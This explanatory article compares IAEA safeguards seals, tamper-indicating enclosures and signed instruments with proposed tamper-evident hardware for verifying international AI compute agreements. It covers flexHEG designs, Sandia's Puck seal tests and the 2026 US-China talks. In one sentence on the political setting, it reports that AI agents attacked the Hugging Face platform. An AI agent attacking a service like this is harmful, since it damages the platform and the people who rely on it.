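# Nuclear safeguards seals and surveillance as models for tamper-evident AI hardware

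## What are nuclear seals and surveillance for, and why are they proposed for AI chips?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses nuclear safeguards to check that states do not divert declared nuclear material or misuse declared facilities. Its inspectors measure the material and compare the results with the state's records. They cannot stay in every plant all year, so between visits they leave seals, which show whether anyone has opened a container or door, and cameras, which photograph the surrounding area. AI governance researchers now propose comparable devices for the chips that train and run AI. They hope these devices would let rival states check each other's promises about AI, months after the event if necessary, without seeing the AI systems themselves.

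### Who inspects whom

Richter notes in *Containment and Surveillance* that the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) requires only states without nuclear weapons to accept International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards. These states must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. Each state usually concludes its own agreement with the IAEA, but the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) members without nuclear weapons share one, to which the European Commission is also a party. The template for these agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which specialists cite by its document number, INFCIRC/153.

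Nuclear safeguards are based on accounting. The state keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks them against its own measurements. For each accounting area, the IAEA then reports how much material is unaccounted for, with the margin of error. The aim is "timely detection" of any diversion of significant quantities, and deterrence through the risk of early detection. Containment (walls, vessels and the seals on them) and surveillance (cameras and other sensors) are secondary, serving as "important complementary measures" to the accounts.

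Under paragraph 75, the Agency may attach seals and install its own surveillance equipment only where the state has agreed and the two have specified this in the Subsidiary Arrangements, the technical document that accompanies each agreement. The state can also object to a particular inspector, though the Board of Governors may take up repeated refusals. The state can send officials to accompany the inspectors it accepts, and it can ask the Agency to study sensitive design information on site instead of taking it away. The Agency may require only the minimum information it needs for its task. The template's negotiators thus had to reconcile inspection with the protection of industrial secrets, which is also the main difficulty in the AI proposals.

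In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. Of these states, 182 had comprehensive safeguards agreements based on INFCIRC/153, while India, Israel and Pakistan accepted safeguards on specific items only. The other five were the NPT's recognised nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), which let the Agency into selected facilities under voluntary offers. Most AI proposals would bind the United States and China first, and an agreement between them would require both to accept verification, which the NPT does not require of either.

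### One sealed container

Suppose a state declares a steel canister of plutonium oxide in a storeroom. An inspector weighs the canister and measures its radiation to establish what it holds and how much. She then threads a wire through the lid and the body, so that nobody can lift the lid without cutting the wire or opening the seal that joins its ends. The seal carries a unique identifier that is impractical to copy, and she records it before she leaves.

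Three months later she comes back and checks the canister without weighing it again. The IAEA describes this check as covering the item's enclosure and the seal's identity and integrity, so she looks for holes or fresh welds in the canister, confirms that the seal is the one she attached, and examines it for signs of opening. If she finds nothing wrong, the canister still holds what it held on her first visit, and the old measurement stands. Inspectors call this continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that an item they once verified has not changed since. If she finds a problem, the record has a gap, and she has to measure again and ask the host for an explanation.

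The host also benefits from this, because inspectors spend less time at its facilities. INFCIRC/153 caps routine inspection of a sealed store at one sixth of a person-year per year. For most other facilities that handle plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, the cap is at least one and a half person-years, nine times as much. The template also limits routine inspection at larger facilities to the intensity needed to maintain continuity of knowledge.

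For some items, a seal does more than save work. Richter observes that much of today's nuclear material sits in thick-walled casks that nobody intends to open for periodic stocktaking. If continuity of knowledge is lost for these casks, an inspector may have no practical way to restore it. Richter also warns that containment and surveillance can only give indications of diversion. A broken seal may be the result of theft or of an accident with a forklift, so someone still has to investigate.

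Seals are also useless on a canister that the inspector doesn't know about. The IAEA focused mainly on declared material until it emerged that Iraq had pursued a secret weapons programme despite a comprehensive safeguards agreement. In May 1997 the IAEA's Board approved a Model Additional Protocol, under which the Agency gets more information and access to more locations. Even so, the search for undeclared activity is slow. In 2024 the Agency had such protocols in force with 137 of the states under comprehensive agreements, but it concluded for only 75 of them that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. A hidden data centre would pose the same problem for an AI agreement.

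### Tamper-evident, tamper-resistant, tamper-responsive

Tamper evidence, tamper resistance and tamper response are easy to confuse, but a shop's cash box can illustrate the differences. Numbered tape across the lid makes the box tamper-evident. A thief can slit the tape in a second, but the owner will notice in the morning. Thick steel and a good lock make the box tamper-resistant, so the thief needs time and tools. A skilled thief may still pick the lock without leaving a trace, so resistance alone doesn't show the owner whether someone has opened the box. Some security firms carry banknotes in tamper-responsive boxes, which squirt ink over the notes when someone forces the box open.

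An inspector's seal "need not prevent access", according to *Chain of Custody, Tags, Seals & Tamper-Indicating Enclosures*, a guide from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation. It only has to record, permanently and unambiguously, that access occurred. Seals therefore deter only those who mind being found out. That includes governments that want to keep their good standing, but a government that has decided to break openly with the inspectors can quickly cut every seal in the country.

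### What states might promise about AI

AI accelerators are chips specialised for the vast amounts of simple arithmetic that AI models require. Several usually sit in one server, a computer that slides into a rack. A large data centre holds thousands of servers, connected by fast network links so that many accelerators can work on one model at once. Engineers measure the size of a training run by its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual additions and multiplications. Petrie and Aarne (2025) argue in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that accelerators are a natural place to check what AI developers do, because the most advanced AI needs a large number of them and their supply chain is highly concentrated.

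The proposed commitments vary considerably in strictness. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. Verification is central to their proposal because the parties do not trust each other. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes milder commitments, such as a limit on the computation used for any one model, or a rule that nobody starts a run above some threshold without international approval. States might also want to confirm where chips are, or that a rival's civilian models run only in known civilian data centres.

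All of these promises achieve little if a state can train models in an undeclared facility. Petrie and colleagues therefore expect that an international body would have to monitor chip factories and keep a register of powerful chips. Two proponents of an October 2026 proposal, the Berkeley professors William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, go further in an interview in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. They want manufacturers to stop making chips that can train new models, perhaps for ten years, and instead make chips that can only run existing ones.

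Seals on AI hardware would serve a different purpose from seals on nuclear material. A seal on a canister of plutonium protects the contents, which are still there when the inspector returns. A computation that a chip performed last month leaves nothing on the chip to measure, and the host controls the logs. An inspector therefore needs a record made at the time of the computation, by equipment that the host could not alter without leaving a sign. A seal on a server would protect that equipment.

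### Hardware-enabled guarantees

Petrie and colleagues call their design for such a record-keeper a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, and describe it in a three-part series of reports for ARIA, the British government's agency for speculative research. Each AI chip, or small group of chips, would share a secure enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which would sit between the AI chip and the outside world and could read the data passing between them. The guarantee processors in many enclosures would authenticate themselves to one another and pool their readings. They could then issue a signed statement, for example that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP to train, without revealing the exact figure or anything about the model's design.

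The signature depends on a secret key inside the enclosure. A host who extracted the key could sign anything, so the enclosure matters as much as the processor. In the full design, any attempt to open the enclosure wipes the key, and the device may blow microscopic fuses in the AI chip, permanently disabling it. States could also have the guarantee processor enforce rules, such as blocking large jobs that lack a valid licence.

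Petrie and Aarne think some purposes need less than this. They distinguish a covert adversary, who wants to cheat without being discovered, from an overt one, who no longer cares about discovery. A tamper-evident enclosure is enough to verify what chips have done, provided nobody could tamper with a large number of devices undetected. To guarantee what chips will do in future, the enclosure must also disable the chip before an attacker can bypass the rules, since otherwise a state could abandon the agreement and keep the hardware.

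Under the weaker arrangement, states keep their word because their rivals would detect cheating in time. Petrie and colleagues report a simple game-theoretic model in which an agreement should be stable if early detection holds a cheat's chance of winning the race to 75 per cent or less, the parties put the risk of catastrophe from uncoordinated development at 10 per cent or more, and they value victory at less than 1.5 times the existing balance of power. Simple payoffs reproduce this threshold. If the existing balance is worth 1, victory 1.5, and both defeat and catastrophe 0, cheating is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, almost the same as staying in the agreement. Faster detection that cut the chance of winning to 60 per cent would lower the value of cheating to 0.81. The numbers are illustrative, and a government that thought the risk of catastrophe negligible would reach a different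 answer.

Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting the seals and round-the-clock cameras used in nuclear inspections to make tampering evident at sites that inspectors can visit. Petrie and colleagues expect early systems to rely on locks, tamper-evident seals, simple sensors and security cameras, and they recommend research on fitting such devices to accelerators already in use.

Much of the attraction of seals is speed, because inspectors could seal existing servers long before the new hardware replaced older chips, if suitable seals existed. Petrie and Aarne estimate that building the new hardware into all leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier work for a further 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. A transition that began at the end of 2026 would finish between the second half of 2030 and late 2034.

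Engineers have many techniques against tampering, but according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), they have not yet tested them extensively on the high-performance chips used in AI training, which give off far more heat than ordinary hardware. A server also needs cooling, cables and occasional repairs, whereas a canister of plutonium can sit undisturbed for years.

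A rival approach relies less on sealed boxes. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) starts from confidential computing, a security feature of current chips that encrypts data while the chip works on it and lets the chip prove which code it ran. He thinks this is probably good enough for commercial models but doubts it would survive a determined attack by a great power, so he would add a neutral data centre, under joint oversight, where both sides could check samples of past work. Harack objects that human inspectors see and remember more than they should. Seals partly avoid this problem because the inspector needs to look only at the outside of the box.

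Neither kind of device can detect a user's intentions. Petrie and colleagues give the example of chips used to search a computer system for weaknesses, where the computation looks the same whether the user means to repair the weaknesses or exploit them. They also concede that the scheme assumes AI could be as dangerous as nuclear technology, and that major states are very unlikely to agree to anything comprehensive until they believe this.

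### The political setting in late 2026

By the second half of 2026, quite a few people in the industry said they believed something like this. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask for a pause. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they reasoned that no lab can risk slowing down alone, and that the same is true of countries. In September, after AI agents had attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI also called for slower development.

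Later that month Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, and their governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for alerting each other to incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both official texts, which differ mainly in that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". Both passages mention an exchange of views on risks and benefits, but neither commits either country to limit anything or admit inspectors.

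The November news did little to change this. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said beforehand that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 16 November, Washington restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and Beijing objected. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that when the presidents met in Shenzhen three days later, Xi urged joint work on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology. Washington's domestic arrangements are voluntary. Six companies have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 under an accord with the White House, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with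 signers of AI accord on Thursday*, but this gives neither government a way to check the other.

The most definite outcome of Shenzhen was an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as Bessent described in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That promise is also among the hardest to verify with a sealed chip. Petrie and colleagues discuss putting guarantee processors inside weapons such as drones, but they consider this more speculative than their other ideas because a military could swap out the chip once a conflict began.

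## How does a loop seal show that it has been opened?

A seal on an AI server would work on the same principle as a seal on a canister of plutonium. The loop seal is the simplest device that uses this principle. It consists of a wire, which passes through the lid of the canister, and a small body that joins the wire's two ends. A passive loop seal has no battery or electronics. IAEA inspectors fit passive loop seals to canisters, casks, room hatches, critical equipment in nuclear plants and the IAEA's own cameras.

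### What the inspector has to establish

Someone can try to open a sealed canister secretly by working the wire loose and putting it back afterwards, or by cutting off the seal and fitting a new one that looks the same. *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (White, Parada and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, explains that the IAEA's requirements cover both methods. Nobody should be able to remove and replace the wire without leaving a sign, and the seal must have a feature that inspectors can measure but a forger cannot reproduce. Inspectors therefore check both the seal's integrity and its identity.

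The foil under the lid of a medicine bottle tears when someone opens the bottle, but one piece of foil looks like the next, so a patient can't tell whether a careful thief has glued on a fresh piece. A serial number adds little because a forger can copy it. Seal designers therefore look for features that arise by chance during manufacture and that even the maker could not reproduce. Security engineers call an object with a measurable feature of this kind a physical unclonable function. *Development of tamper-indicating devices to support the modernization of nuclear inventory management* (2025) describes work on building such features into tags for metal containers of nuclear material. Workers would read the tags by radio, several at a time and without a clear view of them, which would reduce their exposure to radiation.

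### The working life of a metal cap seal

IAEA inspectors have used the metal cap seal, also called the E-CAP or metal cup seal, since the 1960s. It is made of copper and brass and is no larger than a coin. Each seal has a number, and before it is used, staff at IAEA headquarters in Vienna add unique marks to the inside surfaces of its cap and base. Heidi Smartt, a seal specialist at Sandia, told Nuclear Engineering International that they scratch the metal and solder inside it, then take an image of the result. The scratches and solder come out differently every time, so the image records a pattern unique to that seal.

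At the plant, the inspector notes the seal's identity and threads a multistrand wire around the item. She snaps a double copper cap onto the base, which closes the seal over the wire. The marks now face inwards, so a forger would have to open the seal to see what to copy, and an opened seal cannot be reused.

The wire is also hard to repair. For their own seal, White and colleagues chose braided stainless steel wire in a plastic sheath, with an outer diameter of 1.24 millimetres, to match the wire that inspectors use with metal cap seals. The braid has seven strands of nineteen filaments each, so anyone hiding a cut would have to rejoin 133 filaments.

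When the inspector returns, months or years later, she examines the wire and the container. If she finds no sign of tampering, she cuts the wire, fits a new seal and takes the old seal and its wire back to Vienna. A laboratory at headquarters checks returned seals for radiation, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Staff open each seal and compare its inner surfaces with the image on file. They also handle the seal and look for anything suspicious, a check that Smartt calls "relatively subjective".

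The IAEA verified over 17,000 passive seals in 2021, according to its Bulletin. At its General Conference, the IAEA announced a figure of 27,900 seals for the same year without explaining the difference. The announcement refers to seals in general, so the higher figure may include electronic ones. Smartt has since spoken of about 18,000 a year, closer to the Bulletin's count.

Smartt estimates that the material for a metal cap seal costs about a dollar, but that examining the returned seals occupies about two staff members. If two people examine 17,000 seals a year and each works 220 days, each must examine about 39 a day, or one every 12 minutes. If each person costs the IAEA $100,000 a year (an assumed figure), examination adds about $12 to the cost of each seal.

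The metal cap seal is still cheap compared with the alternatives. Smartt's colleague Cody Corbin, a chemist, says the Cobra seal, another IAEA model, costs about $100 and electronic seals can cost a few thousand. At $100 each, 18,000 seals would cost $1.8 million. Any replacement has to be cheap enough for inspectors to use in large numbers.

### Why the IAEA wanted something better

The delay in examining seals matters more than the cost. By the time staff in Vienna open a seal and find that its scratches do not match, the inspector has put a fresh seal on the canister and left the plant. The new seal can show only whether anyone has opened the canister since that visit, so the IAEA has to send someone back to measure the contents again. Meanwhile, whoever opened the canister has more time to move the material or prepare an explanation.

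The age of the metal cap seal's design is another concern, since by 2024 inspectors had been using it for more than 45 years. White and colleagues point out that the longer a seal stays on a container, the more time an adversary has to plan an attack on it, so it is good practice to replace seals periodically. Similarly, an adversary who finds a weakness in a design can exploit it for as long as inspectors use that type of seal.

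In June 2020 the IAEA published *Field-Verifiable Passive Loop Seal*, a request for expressions of interest from companies and inventors. In an accompanying appeal, *Safeguarding the Future*, the IAEA praised the old seal as simple, robust and reliable. It asked whether new materials could make tampering more obvious, and whether an inspector could confirm a seal's authenticity on site without breaking it. The IAEA invited written proposals first and said it might ask for prototypes later.

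The request came with a list of about 40 requirements, and White and colleagues summarise the main ones. Inspectors should be able to check the seal in place with few tools, and the seal should have a unique identifier and a body that reveals tampering. The body should also survive a fall of 1.2 metres and a person stepping on it, and withstand temperatures from –50 to +150 °C for up to three years. An inspector may well leave a seal in place that long, and the IAEA's appeal gave the example of an inspector returning to a container after three years.

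*The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* (Enders, Baird and colleagues, 2021), written by IAEA staff, describes balancing the competing demands of cost, security and usability. It adds that a replacement has to be acceptable for joint use, in which the IAEA shares equipment with another authority, and that the old seal has become part of the culture of safeguards. An inspector who has fitted hundreds of metal cap seals needs no training to fit another, whereas a new type requires new routines, readers to carry and records to keep.

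### The Field Verifiable Passive Seal

The IAEA developed its replacement in-house and called it the Field Verifiable Passive Seal. Like the old seal, it is about the size of a coin and needs no power or maintenance while in use. Its parts are made of aluminium and polycarbonate, a tough plastic, and each has a unique pattern etched into its surface. The inspector can fit the seal without tools.

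The main change is how inspectors check the seal. After attaching it, the inspector takes three reference photographs with a handheld device that has a special lens and light. She enters the seal's location and other details in the accompanying software, and this information goes back to the IAEA with the photographs. At a later visit, an inspector photographs the seal again and compares the new pictures with the old ones on the spot. The software automatically records who attached and checked each seal, where and when. Staff previously tracked this by hand.

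If the comparison fails, the inspector can ask the host for an explanation that day or measure the contents before she leaves. Nicolette Seyffert, who worked on introducing the seal, said that with the reader it is "immediately obvious if a seal was tampered with". This is the IAEA's description of its own product, and its announcement gives no figures for how often the reader misses tampering or reports tampering that did not happen.

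The new procedure also has drawbacks that the IAEA's announcement does not discuss. Inspectors had to replace a metal cap seal whenever they verified it, so an adversary could study any one seal only until the next verification. A seal that inspectors can check in place can stay there for years unless the IAEA regularly replaces it. The comparison also now takes place on the host's premises instead of in Vienna, and the reader, its software and the stored photographs are now part of the evidence. Someone who could alter any of them would not need to touch the seal.

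The IAEA has been slow to replace its copper and brass seals. It made several of the new seals for early use and planned to expand their use from 2023 until they had replaced all the old ones. In its report for the year to 30 June 2025, the IAEA still described the new seal as continuing "to gradually replace" the E-CAP, without saying how many were in use. Inspectors were therefore still using both types two years after the planned expansion began. If the IAEA needs this long to replace one small, simple part, a new seal for AI servers could take years to reach every data centre after engineers finish the design.

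### Sandia's Puck

Sandia's engineers used the IAEA's list to design a different seal, although the IAEA is not their customer and was already developing its own. They wanted inspectors to see tampering at a glance. Their prototype, the Puck, is a transparent disc about 30 millimetres across and 15 millimetres high. Its colourful filling turns black when air gets in.

The filling contains L-DOPA, which the human body uses to make melanin, the pigment in hair and skin. L-DOPA dissolved in an alkaline liquid reacts with oxygen to form a dark, melanin-like substance. The reaction is irreversible, so a thief can't restore the colours by moving the seal into an oxygen-free chamber.

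To hold the liquid in place, the engineers soak it into coloured water beads made of the absorbent material used in nappies. They chop the beads in a blender and mix the pieces with silicone, which sets in about a day. Every Puck has a different pattern of coloured fragments, which serves as its unique identifier. The silicone spaces the fragments out so that the pattern is easier to see. It also lets oxygen through, so a single hole eventually blackens the whole filling.

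Corbin notes that some facilities may not allow an inspector to bring in a camera. There, she could still see from a black filling that someone had broken into the Puck. Bright colours would suggest that the Puck was intact, but without a photograph to compare, she would find it hard to confirm that it was the one she had attached.

The seal's wire passes through the body in two places, so the airtight shell needs four openings. Inside, small teeth grip the wire as a cable tie does, so it slides in only one direction and the inspector needs no tool to fasten it. If someone pulls the wire back hard enough, a thin plastic cone collapses and lets air into the filling. Each opening has a soft, rubber-like plug that must let the inspector push the wire through and then close around it tightly enough to keep air out. White and colleagues regard this as the hardest part of the design.

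Before testing the whole Puck, the engineers added one component at a time and watched for false alarms, in which a Puck turned black without being tampered with. They assembled the Pucks in a glovebox without air, then took them out and observed them for at least three to seven days. Most false alarms appeared within two hours. Of the 83 Pucks assembled for the final tests, one gave a false alarm after leaving the glovebox. Four more changed colour after the engineers inserted the wires, which is about 5 per cent of the remaining 82, or more if some never received a wire. When the engineers pulled the wires out of working Pucks, the filling turned black as intended.

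White and colleagues then tested the prototypes against the IAEA's requirements and some further conditions:

| Condition | IAEA's request | Sandia's test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | Body stays intact after a 1.2 m drop | Drops from 1, 2 and 3 m | No sign of damage |
| Crushing | Body stays intact when a person steps on it | Forces up to 350 lb (about 159 kg), in two directions | No sign of damage |
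| Temperature | –50 to +150 °C for up to three years | Five temperatures from –30 to +70 °C, for up to four days | Visible darkening at 55 and 70 °C |
| Ultraviolet light | – | Up to 500 hours of exposure, switching on and off | Similar darkening |
| Radiation | – | 12 days in a container with a plutonium-beryllium neutron source | Almost completely black when touching the source, unchanged 15 to 20 cm away |

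The Puck easily met the mechanical requirements. Its filling darkened in the temperature test, even though the test covered only about half the requested range and lasted four days instead of three years. Sustained heat would be a problem for any seal of this type on or near warm equipment, including servers.

The heated Pucks had darkened but still worked. When the engineers drilled a 1.6-millimetre hole in them, the filling turned black within one to two hours. The Pucks closest to the radiation source were already so dark that drilling made no visible difference. An inspector who found one of these would see a sign of tampering even if nobody had opened it, and could not tell if someone opened it later.

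### Why the Pucks darkened

Pucks also darkened at room temperature, but more slowly. To find the cause, White and colleagues built 85 more Pucks in 17 versions, with one pair of plugs, two pairs or none. They varied the silicone and how they layered it, and painted the plugs of some Pucks with clear nail polish to keep air out. Every Puck with plugs aged significantly, to varying degrees, and some became dark enough after three to four months for an inspector to suspect tampering. Only the Pucks without plugs still looked fresh after more than four months. Neither the layering nor the nail polish helped noticeably.

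White (2024) reports five false alarms after three days and about 20 after 128 days in *Puck Passive Loop Seal*, the slides for the conference talk. The slides describe 70 Pucks in 14 versions, but the paper describes 85 in 17, so between 24 and 29 per cent of the Pucks gave false alarms within about four months. The proportion was probably higher among usable seals, because the set included Pucks without plugs, which could never serve as loop seals.

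White and colleagues traced the problem to the plugs, which are soft when freshly printed but rigid and brittle after several months. They hypothesize that some component of the material evaporates and leaves tiny pores, through which air seeps into the filling.

The softness that lets the wire through thus also seems to make the plug seal less tightly later. A solid lid would solve the ageing problem, but nobody could thread a wire through the Puck. Sandia planned to try other rubber-like materials and different plug dimensions, such as a thicker plug. White and colleagues expect a thicker plug of the same material to delay the ageing but not prevent it.

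The Puck also starts ageing when it is assembled, before an inspector fits it. After two months in a storeroom and in luggage, it might have only a month or two left before it began to look suspicious, which would make it useless on a container that inspectors visit once a year.

One idea on White's slides is to use the ageing as another identifying feature. Each Puck darkens in its own way, and a forger might struggle to copy the pattern. This seems optimistic, because the inspector compares a seal with a photograph from the day she attached it, and changes between visits make the comparison harder. To use ageing as an identifier, she would need to know how a genuine Puck should look after a given time at a given temperature. The engineers have also considered beads of a single colour, which might make the ageing less conspicuous but could also give the inspector less of a pattern to check.

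### Missed tampering and false alarms

Sandia's work shows that an inspector may miss that a seal was opened, or may see signs of an opening that never happened. Engineers can often reduce one of these errors only by increasing the other. In the Puck, oxygen blackens the filling whether it enters through a drill hole or a worn plug, so the same reaction causes both true and false alarms. A less sensitive filling would keep its colour longer, but a small hole might then leave little trace.

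Inspectors face the same choice when they decide what counts as suspicious. If they treat any darkening as tampering, many innocent hosts will have to explain themselves. If they accept brown Pucks and question only black ones, a thief who lets in a little air and closes the hole quickly may escape notice. Under either rule, a Puck that has turned black by itself will look suspicious.

The timing of a false alarm also matters. If a Puck darkens within two hours of fitting, an inspector who is still at the plant can replace it, losing a cheap seal and some time. If it darkens four months later, when nobody is watching, she cannot tell a bad plug from a break-in. She loses continuity of knowledge and has to measure the contents again if she can. With 17,000 seals a year, even a 1 per cent rate of late false alarms would require 170 investigations.

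Frequent false alarms also make cheating easier. If a quarter of all seals darken without any interference, a host who has opened a container can blame the plugs, and the inspector will struggle to prove otherwise. She may also get used to dark seals and stop looking closely. A government wrongly accused of tampering has reason to resent the inspections and may refuse the next one.

The metal cap seal's copper and brass don't react to a few months in a warm room as the Puck's filling does, but the seal gives no conspicuous signal that it has been opened. Much therefore depends on the judgement of whoever examines it in Vienna. Sandia simulated tampering mainly by drilling into Pucks and pulling out their wires. This confirmed that the chemistry works, but it was a much easier test than an attack by experts who have studied the seal and want to leave no trace.

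## How can a whole box show that it has been penetrated?

A loop seal guards only an opening. If someone drills through the side of a canister, takes out some of the plutonium oxide and plugs the hole, the inspector will find the seal on the lid intact. Busboom, Sequeira and colleagues (2007), in work from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, note that an attacker might likewise cut through the shell of a flask carrying mixed-oxide fuel, a blend of uranium and plutonium oxides, without disturbing its seals.

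A seal on the lid shows only whether someone has used the lid, so inspectors also need boxes that reveal damage anywhere on their surface. *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, A Current Survey* (Smartt and Gastelum, 2015) defines a tamper-indicating enclosure as one in which an attack leaves physical evidence. The enclosure still needs a seal, because opening an unsealed door leaves no mark on the walls. Tamper-indicating enclosures are the nuclear safeguards equipment closest to the casing that AI researchers want to put around a chip.

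Smartt and Gastelum consider enclosures as important as seals, but researchers have studied them less. Sandia's training slides *Containment and Surveillance, An Overview* (2013) describe the subject as complex and "still lacking sufficient attention". One difficulty is that the IAEA can design the cabinets that hold its own instruments, but plants choose the canisters, casks and vaults that hold nuclear material, and they may not let an inspector coat or modify them.

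### Surfaces that are hard to repair

The simplest enclosures have a surface that is easy to damage but hard to restore. One example is anodised aluminium, which has a layer of aluminium oxide grown on it by an electrical or chemical process. A drill breaks the oxide and exposes the bare metal, which has a different texture. The IAEA powder-coats its equipment cabinets because this makes repairs easier to spot. Savannah River National Laboratory in the United States developed a transparent coating that glows under ultraviolet light, so an inspector with a lamp can look for gaps in it.

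Some materials also identify the box. The Sample Vial Secure Container, a small plastic container for liquid samples of nuclear material, has coloured swirls that form in the mould and differ between containers. Ceramic and glass bodies shatter when someone attacks them, and the attacker would then have to reassemble the fragments. An inspector can also cover an object in several layers of shrink wrap printed with different ink patterns, then heat the wrap and photograph it. This takes few tools, but Sandia warns in its slides that the wrap is not very durable and recommends it mainly for odd shapes or as a supplement to other seals.

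None of these surfaces needs power. The inspector checks them by eye or with a camera or lamp, which keeps the cost low but works less well as the box gets bigger. A cabinet 2 metres high, 60 centimetres wide and 80 centimetres deep has a surface of about 6.6 square metres, more than 2,000 times that of Sandia's Puck, and one side may stand against a wall. A hole that would be conspicuous on the Puck could escape notice on the cabinet. Smartt and Gastelum conclude that the visible sign of tampering should grow with the size of the object. Their example is hematite, a reflective mineral that engineers embed as flakes in small seals. An image reader can detect disturbed flakes, but the method is not feasible for a wall or even a large cabinet panel.

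Ordinary wear can also be mistaken for tampering. In a working plant, trolleys and tools scratch and dent the box, and the inspector has to decide which marks might be signs of penetration.

### Materials that change colour

The Puck is an enclosure as well as a loop seal, because a hole drilled anywhere in its body blackens the filling. An inspector can see the change without power or an instrument. The false alarms that White and colleagues saw would probably be worse on a large container, which would need an airtight layer over its whole surface and so would have many more places where a slow leak could start.

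A colour change is easier to rely on over a short period, because the material has little time to age. The IAEA uses adhesive paper seals for jobs that last 24 hours or less, and Sandia's slides mention research into inks for these seals that would change colour irreversibly if someone tried to lift the paper with heat, cold or a solvent.

### Layers that register a break

Engineers can also build a light path or an electrical circuit into the wall, so that a drill interrupts it. Optical fibres, thin strands of glass or plastic that carry light, can run through the walls of a housing, and if someone cuts one, light no longer reaches its far end. The Ceramic Seal, a joint project of Sandia and Savannah River, has conductive layers in its cap. Oak Ridge National Laboratory designed a "Whole Container Seal" from conductive fabric, with nodes that measure the fabric's electrical resistance and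 register a puncture.

Other sensors monitor the space inside the box. If that space is permanently dark, a light sensor can register light entering through a hole. Engineers can also measure pressure, vapour or radio signals. A careful thief might avoid triggering the light sensor by working in the dark. Smartt and Gastelum point out that a pressure sensor helps only if a hole would change the pressure.

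An active layer of this kind can report a break immediately, without an inspector present, and it covers the back and underside of a container even where nobody can reach them. The inspector reads a log or receives a message. The disadvantages are cost, complexity and the need for continuous power, which may rule such layers out where inspections are far apart, where the facility does not allow them, or underwater. Coverage depends on how closely engineers space the fibres, since a 2-millimetre drill could pass between fibres 5 millimetres apart.

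Sensors also leave less durable evidence. A hole in anodised aluminium remains, but a spliced fibre carries light again, and a box with a plugged hole is dark again. The device therefore has to record the interruption in memory that nobody can erase, and the inspector needs proof that the record is genuine. The same applies to rooms, where microwave or infrared sensors can detect a person who enters but return to normal when the person leaves.

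### How the IAEA protects its own instruments

The IAEA uses these techniques on enclosures that guard measuring instruments, which resemble the AI proposals more closely than a sealed canister does. Its cameras and electronic seals work for months with no inspector present. Richter notes that inspectors must be able to recognise falsified data, and that the equipment must therefore reveal tampering.

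Modern instruments sign their data. A camera, for example, uses a secret key to calculate a code from each picture, and if someone later alters the picture, the code no longer matches. This protects the picture only after it is signed. Someone who opened the camera could copy the key or feed in a false picture for the camera to sign.

Sandia's slides therefore recommend placing the sensor, its electronics and the component that generates and signs the data inside a tamper-indicating enclosure. The computers that later store and transmit the data can be ordinary commercial products, because inspectors would notice if someone altered signed data there. Engineers then have to protect only a small volume. The flexHEG design for AI chips takes the same approach. Where a sensor cannot sign its own data, the cable also needs protection. Inspectors have used metal conduit for this and checked it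 by eye, but this method needs improvement, according to Sandia's slides.

The DCM-C5 camera combines two of the techniques described above. An inspector can check its anodised aluminium housing for damage, and optical fibres in the walls let the electronics detect a cut between inspections. By mid-2025 the IAEA had almost finished replacing its ageing cameras with models based on the DCM-C5 and a related module, the DCM-A1. By 2013 it had also approved a single cabinet design for larger equipment. The cabinet's coating, surface finish, welds and seals protect its contents.

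A housing cannot protect the scene in front of the lens. If someone put a large photograph of a full storeroom in front of the camera, an intact and genuine camera would sign a picture of the photograph. So inspectors also have to consider whether what the instrument records is real.

### Instruments that scan the plant's containers

When a container belongs to the plant and nobody may modify it, inspectors can look for changes in the container itself. An eddy-current instrument uses a magnetic field to induce small circulating currents in metal. These currents depend on the metal's conductivity and magnetic properties, which vary slightly from place to place, especially at welds. Each container therefore has its own signature, which changes if someone cuts, drills, plugs or re-welds it. In flash thermography, the inspector briefly heats the surface and watches the heat spread with an infrared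 camera. Sednev, Lider and colleagues, of Tomsk Polytechnic University in Russia, propose using the microstructure of a cask and its weld as a fingerprint, which an ultrasonic scan could read below the surface.

These instruments need power only during the inspection. But the inspector needs a reference scan from an earlier visit, and training or software to interpret the new one. Eddy currents work only in conductive materials, and some operators may not allow such instruments near their containers.

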